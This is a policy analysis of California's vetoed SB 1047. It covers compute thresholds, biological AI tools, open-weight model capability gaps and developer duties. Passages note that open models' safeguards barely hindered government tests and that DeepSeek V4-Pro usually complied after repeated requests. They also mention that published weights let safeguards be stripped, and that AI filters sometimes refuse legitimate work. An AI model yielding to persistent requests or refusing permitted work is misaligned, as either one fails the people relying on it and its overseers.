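At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasized that general-purpose models give more people access to biological knowledge, while others thought specialized tools might extend what skilled people can do. If both groups are right, the two kinds of model help different attackers, and which kind is more dangerous depends partly on whether many amateurs are a greater threat than a few experts.

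General models matter more for amateurs, because someone who can't run a biology experiment has little use for a protein design tool. Three recent studies summarized by NTI tested whether language models help non-experts. A randomized trial found no statistically significant benefit for novices doing hands-on laboratory work with the models of mid-2025. In another study, participants with a language model completed more laboratory goals, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The third found a substantial benefit for biology tasks done entirely on a computer. These studies don't settle how much newer models could help a novice, and the models have improved quickly. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, reports that the leading models now score higher than human experts on its measures. In April 2026, according to NTI, OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their newest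 models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with a new catastrophic weapon.

This supports SB 1047's focus on the most capable general models better than it supports Newsom's complaint. Specialized models can also come from the richest AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, also released in April 2026, is built for biology and drug discovery. If OpenAI made it by adapting a model above the threshold, SB 1047's duties would probably have applied to it.

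The distinction between general and specialized models is also becoming less clear, because a general model can now operate specialized ones. People used to need the skill to install and run awkward research software before they could use biological tools. NTI says coding agents have made much of that software accessible to people who can describe what they want, although the companies' safeguards often block even legitimate requests. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, focuses on this combination and notes that many analytic and defensive tools are much less worrying. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that language models and open-source biological tools together lower barriers.

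SB 1047 would have covered part of that combination. It would have required a risk assessment for large general models, and a serious assessment would include what a model can do with freely available tools. But the bill would have done nothing about experts who can use those tools without a chatbot's help, or about agents built on smaller general models. Newsom's forecast is most convincing for attacks by experts. There are fewer experts than amateurs, but experts are the ones who can do the laboratory work.

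### Models that are dangerous because of where they are

Some small models are dangerous only because of what they are connected to. Suppose a chemical plant uses a tiny model to control the pressure in a tank. If the model fails, people may die. But an attacker who copied the model would gain nothing, and the same model would be harmless in a coffee machine. The plant's owner can fix the problem with a mechanical valve that releases the pressure even if the model fails.

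A biological design tool is different, because an attacker can run a copy anywhere and it will be as useful as the original. Rules about high-risk uses, such as the EU's rules for safety components, suit the pressure controller but do little to prevent misuse of the design tool.

Newsom didn't separate the two, and his three factors describe only the first. A DNA model that a research institute puts online is not deployed in a high-risk environment and makes no critical decisions. It may have learned only from published bacterial genomes, which are not sensitive in the usual sense of being personal information. A law based on his criteria could therefore miss the kind of small model that best supports his complaint.

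### A second rule or no threshold

In biology, the evidence supports a weaker claim about small models than the one Newsom made. Some models far below SB 1047's threshold have abilities that could contribute to one of the harms the bill lists. Nobody has shown that these models are as dangerous as the largest general models, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they are less dangerous in the hands of most attackers.

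A separate rule for biological models fits the problem much better than dropping or lowering the size threshold, and a legislature could add one without changing the threshold of 10^26. Dropping the threshold would release general models from scrutiny without covering any biological ones. Lowering it to 10^23 for all models would cover hundreds of them, most of which have nothing to do with biology.

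Compute could help decide which biological models that rule covers, but it shouldn't be the only test. It is probably more informative to know whether a developer trained on data about dangerous viruses and what the tool is designed to predict. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report that recommends protecting certain biological tools and datasets as part of a wider plan, which includes controlling the materials for a weapon. Congress is also considering a bill that would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The requirement would apply regardless of which model an attacker had used, if any. NTI reports doubts about whether this screening would keep up with AI design tools.

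The duties would also have to be lighter than SB 1047's. For a university group whose training run cost $1 million, an annual outside audit could take up a large part of the budget. Requiring a documented risk assessment before release would be more reasonable.

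## Whether general models below the threshold catch up

Most models below SB 1047's threshold are general-purpose models, not biology models, and were weaker than the leading ones when they came out. But the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a later model may match an earlier leader while staying under 10^26 operations. How much this supports Newsom's argument depends on how long it takes to catch up, and on whether a model below the threshold ever reaches a dangerous ability before any model above it does.

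### Better algorithms and data

Researchers keep finding better ways to design models, choose training data and run the training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because the methods improved.

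Nobody has a reliable figure for how much better methods alone reduce the compute that language models need. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets a median factor of about 10, but the results range from 2 to 400 and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. One difficulty is that comparing models released close together can produce absurd yearly rates. If a model needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the implied yearly factor is 5^12, or about 244 million.

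The table assumes that an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. It shows how much compute it would take to train a model with the same ability later, and what that compute would cost at the price Heim and Koessler assumed.

| Yearly reduction | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million |
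| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | $700,000 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, models well below the threshold gain the ability within a year. The rate mostly affects who can afford to build one, from a company with millions of dollars to spend at the slowest rate to what could be a determined hobbyist at the fastest.

The fastest rates probably don't apply to hobbyists, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, some of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms comes from companies training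 larger models, and developers with small budgets benefit less.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, by fine-tuning them or letting them practise tasks and rewarding success. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai made its August 2026 model GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model much more post-training. On some benchmarks GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best American models. The extra post-training also used compute, but Z.ai did not have to train a larger model.

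### Distillation

A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47 percent.

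Distillation can spread a dangerous ability cheaply, but it is unlikely to produce a new one because it needs a capable model to copy from.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distilling American models. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts that distillation is the main cause. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3 to more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute, and Lambert points out that a company can't get the environments, or the infrastructure to run them, by copying another model's answers. But he mentions recent research that found simple ways to extract the hidden reasoning of leading models, and Chinese companies could use these methods on a large scale.

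### More computing per answer

A finished model can do better if it works longer on each problem, either reasoning through more steps or making many attempts and choosing among them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) offers an explanation for the previously observed pattern that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute. Under this pattern, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 words of reasoning adds ten points to a model's score, gaining another ten requires going from 10,000 to 100,000.

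None of this computing counted towards SB 1047's threshold. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are only illustrative, and they seem to overstate how much extra reasoning can help a weak model.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that inference has become cheap, but that using more of it doesn't always improve a model's results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus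 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled, and its remaining tokens didn't get it any further. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### Hooker's critique in 2024

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Legislature, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that small models were already overtaking large ones. She pointed out that Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

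Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, an AI company that turned her argument into advice for policymakers. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) predicted that more and more models well below a compute threshold might outperform models above it while facing less oversight.

The comparisons do less damage to the case for compute thresholds than they seem to, because a model's parameter count alone doesn't determine its training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. So Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but only about 5 times as much training compute. Both were far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Poor results from many large models on a leaderboard also don't show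 that the best models are small, which is what would matter to a regulator looking for the most capable ones.

Hooker had a better argument against fixed thresholds. She wrote that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, that no government had justified choosing 10^26 over another figure, and that a fixed threshold is a poor fit because the relationship between compute and risk is changing rapidly.

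Heim and Koessler criticized Hooker's account of what thresholds are for and replied that she had misdescribed the laws that use them. They expected efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Hooker's critique leaves out another of their points, that even if the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold, the threshold need not, because society may by then be better at coping with models of that ability.

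That last point still seems right. The expectation of gradual change is harder to judge, because even a smooth tenfold improvement each year can be too fast for a state agency that updates its figures annually.

### o1 and DeepSeek

About two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, probably would not have been covered models, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models. He thought SB 1047 was becoming outdated before it could become law. He added that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks.

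Ball's point about o1 is more serious than the one about 8-billion-parameter models, because o1 was a new kind of model from a leading company, not one catching up with others. Nobody showed that o1 could cause a critical harm, so the bill would not have missed a known danger, but it could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

He also warned that developers might learn to split a training run among many data centres. This could have defeated SB 1047's checks on people who rent computing power, because each data centre might handle only a small part of the run. It would not have changed whether the bill covered the finished model, since the bill counted all the operations used to train it.

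DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that training an updated version from May took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, that much compute costs $2.8 million, excluding staff and experiments. The updated R1 scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, had the same score and used about eight times as much training compute, but SB 1047 would not have covered either model.

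### Which recent models the bill would have covered

The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for some leading models, with their scores on the same index. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Probably |
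| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No estimate | 157 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | No estimate | 156 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 | Unknown |

Grok 4, from xAI, is the only model here that the bill would fairly clearly have covered. Its training compute would cost about $350 million at Heim and Koessler's price, well above the bill's dollar floor. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about the same score on the index and about 1/86 of the compute. The index has wide margins of error and does not measure danger, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient. Still, Cohere predicted this outcome in 2024, and the gap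 is much larger than those in Hooker's examples.

GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the bill's supporters. It was OpenAI's flagship, and it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. If the compute estimate is roughly right, SB 1047 would not have covered what was probably the most capable model available in August 2025. GPT-5's true compute would have to be just over 1.5 times the estimate to pass 10^26 operations. To pass the dollar floor as well, it would have to be about 2.2 times the estimate at Heim and Koessler's price.

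Whether the leading closed models of 2026 would be covered is guesswork. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would have passed 10^26 operations by 2026, which suggests that several of the leaders are above the threshold. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest training runs in Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that they are still growing exponentially, but cautions that estimates for recent models may change. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, so when Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations, it looked for ones that scored as well as models known to be above that level. That is a sensible way to compile a list, but a list of models chosen by their scores can't show whether compute still predicts ability.

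It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, though it probably would not have. Willison (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is "small" only in the sense that its training compute may fall below the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards the compute. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. If Kimi K3 uses a tenth of its parameters and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the main training run took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Reaching the bill's threshold of 10^26 would have taken about 60 trillion tokens. Both assumptions could be wrong, and post-training would add to the total.

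### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can obtain them and nobody can recall them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap in general ability is short but has not been closing.

The gap in hacking ability is a little longer. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. It says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try to maximise their performance. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight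 model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in an entry dated 16 October 2026, puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months on a separate index of hacking ability. A week later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders can try to train the missing skills back in. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on one independent index of general progress.

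The release dates make the open models look somewhat closer than they are. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months on testing and probably have much better models in-house. He also thinks Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks, and that GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of things than its American rivals. But for misuse, the gap between releases is arguably the right one to measure, because a model poses little threat from attackers who can't use it yet.

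### Where new dangers appear first

Cheaper training does not necessarily help small developers overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency. An "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets each developer get better performance from a given budget. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they should keep discovering new abilities first while older ones spread to other developers. Their lead can shrink if performance approaches a ceiling, and a leader that publishes a model's weights gives up its lead on that model.

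The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it generally because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

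Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better Mythos was in practice at finding flaws, which an attacker also has to do.

Mythos Preview fits the prediction that new dangers appear first among the largest spenders. No small developer had produced a similar model by April. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending makes it likely that the model passed 10^26 training operations, but it isn't proof, since OpenAI was also rich when it trained GPT-5.

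AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3, released in August, apparently had not reproduced them, since 6 to 7 months before its release was January or February 2026, when neither of those models was out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher, which suggests that open models may now be closer, but its score comes from a different test.

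### The first model and the later copies

There is strong evidence that SB 1047's threshold would have missed later copies. Every open-weight model in the table used less than 10^25 operations, so even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would have missed them. An even lower threshold would have covered some of them, along with many harmless models, but only until efficiency improved again.

A copy can also be more dangerous than the original, even if it is less capable, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw it once the weights are public. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied after a few more requests. This partly supports Newsom's phrase "even more dangerous", though the danger comes from the open release rather than the amount of compute. The leading copies are Chinese,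 so California would have struggled to enforce safety duties against their developers at any threshold.

The evidence is mixed on whether models above the threshold reach dangerous abilities first. Mythos Preview came from the kind of developer the bill targeted, and was perhaps the kind of model it targeted too. GPT-5 also came from such a developer but probably fell below the threshold. OpenAI still chose to treat its reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. So the threshold could have missed the first dangerous model, because a rich company doesn't always put its money into one enormous training run. Newsom described a different failure, in which the danger comes from small models outside the leading companies. By late 2026, no general model of that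 kind had clearly been the first to reach a catastrophic ability.

Even the copies have not yet done visible harm on a large scale. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But both polls predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a survey of individuals would be a poor way to detect attacks on power companies or hospitals.

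Even if other models later match the first one, a threshold that covers the first gives defenders time to prepare. Project Glasswing used that time to fix software flaws, much as Pilz and colleagues had recommended in 2023, when they suggested that leading developers use their best models to build defences before weaker developers catch up. At the current pace, defenders may have only about half a year, which is enough to fix many flaws provided somebody has tested the leading model and told them what to fix.

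## What the bill would have required of ordinary uses

Newsom's complaint about basic functions concerned models that SB 1047 did cover. He objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards" to trivial work whenever a large system did it. But the bill had no rules about functions. It put duties on developers of covered models, on the auditors they hired, and on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the only others with obligations were developers' contractors, who could not retaliate against whistleblowers. A developer was anyone who trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one with enough computing that the result counted as a new covered model.

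### A shop and a hospital

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds. It pays the developer of a covered model for access, writes instructions and connects the model to its order records. The shop has not trained anything, so it is not a developer under the bill. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a copy of a covered model combined with other software is a covered model derivative, and the company that trained the original remains responsible for it. The shop would not have had to test anything, hire an auditor or file paperwork with the state. If the chatbot promised a refund that the shop didn't owe, other laws, which the bill left unchanged, would apply.

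The developer also could not have passed its liability on to the shop as a condition of access. Under the text in AGORA, such a term in a customer contract would have been void, though the developer could still have raised its prices.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, using a model that cost $200,000 to train. All three of Newsom's factors are present, since an emergency room is a high-risk environment, the decision is critical and the records are sensitive. But the model is far below the threshold, so neither the hospital nor the seller would have had any duties under SB 1047. If the program sent heart attack patients to the back of the queue, their families would have had to rely on other law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the common law already requires AI developers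 to take reasonable care that their products don't harm people.

If the shop and the hospital swapped models, neither would have any duties under the bill, just as before. The developer of the large model would have the same duties when serving the hospital as it had when serving the shop. So Newsom was right that the bill's requirements did not depend on the setting, but wrong if he meant that the shop would have had to meet a standard.

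### A company that fine-tunes

An insurer might download a covered open-weight model and fine-tune it on old letters to customers so that it writes in the company's style. The insurer's duties under the bill would have depended on how much computing the fine-tuning used. The table uses Heim and Koessler's assumption that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

| Insurer's spending on computing | Operations | Result under the bill | Who owes the duties |
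|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | No new covered model | The original developer, as supporters read the bill |
| $12 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | Covered model derivative | The original developer |
| $25 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | New covered model | The insurer |

The first row is qualified because the bill's definition of a derivative, read literally, left out models made by cheap fine-tuning, apparently through a drafting error. Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047*, on thezvi, assigns these models to the original developer, which is surely what the Legislature intended.

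If the insurer had spent $25 million on fine-tuning, it would have become a developer itself. It would have had to write a safety protocol before starting and pay for an audit every year, even though its model only writes letters. This case comes closest to the burden Newsom described, because the duties fall on the company that performs the basic function. It would also have been rare, because fine-tuning usually takes 1 percent of the original training compute, which would cost about $1 million for a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold.

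The limit depends on how much someone spends on fine-tuning, not on what the fine-tuning does. Someone who spent $50,000 on removing the model's safeguards would not have been a developer and would have had no duties under SB 1047, although using the modified model in an attack would still have been a crime.

### The developer's duties

The company that trained the model would have had to do most of the work. Before training, it would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have needed a way to stop the training and shut down every copy under its control.

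The bill would also have required the company to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, whether the model could help someone create another dangerous one, and when the company would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. The company would have had to put senior staff in charge, publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General, though it could have blacked out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public.

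Before using or releasing the finished model, the company would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model. Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, the company would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

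The bill's pre-use duties applied to using a model for any purpose other than training, evaluation or obeying the law. Read literally, they would have stopped a developer's own employee from asking a new model to tidy up an email until the company had assessed the model for weapons risks. Newsom could have used this as his example of a stringent standard applied to a basic function. The rule had a good reason, since a model that can act by itself might do damage inside the company before any customer sees it, but it made no exception for harmless office work.

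A new product built on the model would probably not have required a new assessment. The bill required developers to assess the covered model, and it waived the 30-day statement for a derivative if the developer had already filed one for the original. It did not state outright that one assessment covered every later product, though a cautious lawyer might have wanted it to.

The bill would have required the company to review its protocol and safeguards every year and, from 2026, to pay for a yearly outside audit and publish the report with redactions. Each year that the model stayed in use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement describing the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

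The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft or escape of the model, the failure of critical controls, and a model doing things that no user had requested. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so a chatbot insulting a customer would not have qualified. If a hacker got the shop's chatbot to explain how to attack a city's water system, the developer would probably have had to report it, but the shop would not.

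These duties would have been the same whether the model wrote recipes or helped to run a power plant. The bill took account of use in only a few places. A developer shutting down a model would have had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power plant. The duties also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract.

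### Where the bill weighed risk

The bill would have required a developer to test its model for the risk of mass casualties even if customers used it only for recipes, but not to test the quality of the recipes. Its duties covered only critical harms, which it defined as a short list of disasters, and the Legislature narrowed that definition further with exclusions that would have protected many ordinary uses.

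An earlier draft of the bill exempted any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the draft, its maker might have escaped the law by arguing that anyone can pick up a knife. The committee therefore limited the exemption to information that people could find elsewhere.

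If attackers combined a covered model with other software, the harm also didn't count under the bill unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. If a group designed a pathogen with a small biological model and used a large chatbot to correct the spelling in its notes, the chatbot's developer would not have been responsible for the attack. This comes close to an exemption for basic functions, although it limited only which harms developers had to prevent, and they still had to complete the paperwork.

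Finally, the developer would have had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that this standard weighs the burden of a precaution against its benefit. A company whose model had shown no dangerous ability could therefore have justified light safeguards. Kohler and Klaus argue that the bill mostly clarified what developers had to do to meet a duty they already had.

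Newsom wanted requirements based on the danger of the setting where a model is used, rather than on the danger of the model itself, as in the bill. In his sentence about basic functions, he does not mention that the bill took the model's danger into account.

One deletion from the bill, however, supports Newsom. Earlier in 2024 the bill had a "limited duty exemption" that spared developers most of the requirements if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability. According to the Assembly committee, developers had to decide this before training, when they had no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly called this a catch-22. The committee could have moved the decision to after testing, but it removed the exemption instead. It explained that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky and that it made "little sense" to exempt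 some of them. The Legislature had therefore considered exempting harmless large models and dropped the idea.

### What would have reached the shop

Mowshowitz replied to Newsom on thezvi that the bill "does not restrict functions at all". He wrote that it was concerned only with whether a model was safe to release in general, and that after that "you're in the clear". This is true of the shop, which would have had no duties under the bill, but it overstates the freedom of the developer, who would have faced audits and annual statements for years. The ban on offering a model with an unreasonable risk would also have continued after release. If researchers had found a year later that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer might have had to withdraw it, and the shop would then have lost its chatbot.

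Newsom's complaint makes most sense as a point about how ordinary products depend on the models they are built on. The bill's duties would have applied to a model regardless of its use, so their cost, and any delay they caused, could have reached every product built on it. If tests for weapons risks had delayed a model's release by two months, recipe websites and language tutors would have had to wait for it too, although they had nothing to do with weapons.

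The delay would have been a drawback, but probably a small one for basic functions, because the shop could have kept using the previous model. A delay matters more for uses that need the new model's extra ability, such as drug research, which is not a basic function.

Developers could also have given different customers different access. The bill let them take safeguards into account when testing, and the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe depends partly on who can use it and how. A developer could have sold shops a filtered version while withholding the full model, or offered the model only to customers it trusted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

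Filters sometimes refuse innocent requests. A recipe writer would seldom notice a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, but a microbiologist might notice it every day. These refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, and they are not the people Newsom described.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't treat customers differently in any of these ways. The recipe writer and the terrorist get the same file, and either can remove the safeguards.

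The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill would make developers build a shutdown switch into their models and would hold developers liable for uses they couldn't control. It wanted users who intended harm to be liable instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed the shutdown complaint by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls. If an insurer ran one of Meta's published models on its own machines, Meta would not have needed a way to turn it off.

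The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards covered all derivatives, including modified copies on other people's computers. The committee was uneasy about how much fine-tuning the bill allowed and doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of the result. The Legislature later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", an easier standard that does not require a guarantee.

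Lee wrote in Understanding AI that, even after that change, the bill came close to banning large open-weight models. He thought the main problem was the rule about modified copies. He thought the biggest companies could easily have afforded the other provisions and were already taking many of the precautions.

Mowshowitz disagreed on thezvi, arguing that a developer would be liable for a catastrophe only if its lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled it. He thought Meta shouldn't publish a model if it couldn't take reasonable care to prevent a disaster the model made possible, and that ordinary negligence law might already make Meta pay for such a disaster. He added that the shutdown rule was more lenient toward open models than closed ones, because developers of open models could ignore copies they no longer controlled.

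Each seems to be right about a different kind of model. The protocol had to cover later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Developers would therefore have found it very hard to lawfully publish a model that could help build a weapon once its safeguards were removed. They could have published a large model as before if it was harmless even without safeguards. Lee's near-ban applies to the dangerous models, though nervous lawyers might have extended it to some harmless ones.

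If a developer had withheld a model's weights because of what a stranger might do with them, a shop could not have run that model on its own computers to save money or keep its customers' data private. This is the best case for Newsom's complaint, but it would have applied only to models above the threshold. The leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 for which Epoch AI has estimates used less than a tenth of the bill's compute threshold, so a shop that wanted a free model to answer questions about refunds would still have had many to choose from.

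### What compliance would have cost

The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled what the companies already claimed to do. If those claims were true, the bill would have added only the cost of doing it formally, for which the committee gave no figure.

To estimate the cost of the audits, Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000, though he admitted that very few people had traded in it. He thought audits were highly unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of what a developer spent on training compute. That is a little optimistic, because two annual audits at $500,000 each would already cost 1 percent of $100 million, and a model may stay in use for longer than two years. Even so, five such audits would come to only 2.5 percent. Testing, security and legal advice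 would have cost extra.

A proposed federal rule, which offers a rough comparison, would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. Industry groups said the estimate was much too low, and one technology executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the bill's $100 million floor, but SB 1047 would have required much more than reports.

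If compliance had cost a developer $5 million a year, and the developer had earned $500 million a year from the model, passing on the entire cost would have raised prices by 1 percent. A shop that paid $200 a month for its chatbot would have paid $2 more a month.

Opponents expected much worse. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appears on a California Chamber of Commerce website, predicts that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries would close or move away. It contains no estimate of compliance costs and describes the potential loss as difficult to quantify. Most of its figures measure the size of the industry, such as the $27.4 billion that investors put into San Francisco Bay Area AI startups in 2023. They indicate how much California could lose but don't measure the likelihood that the bill would cause the loss.

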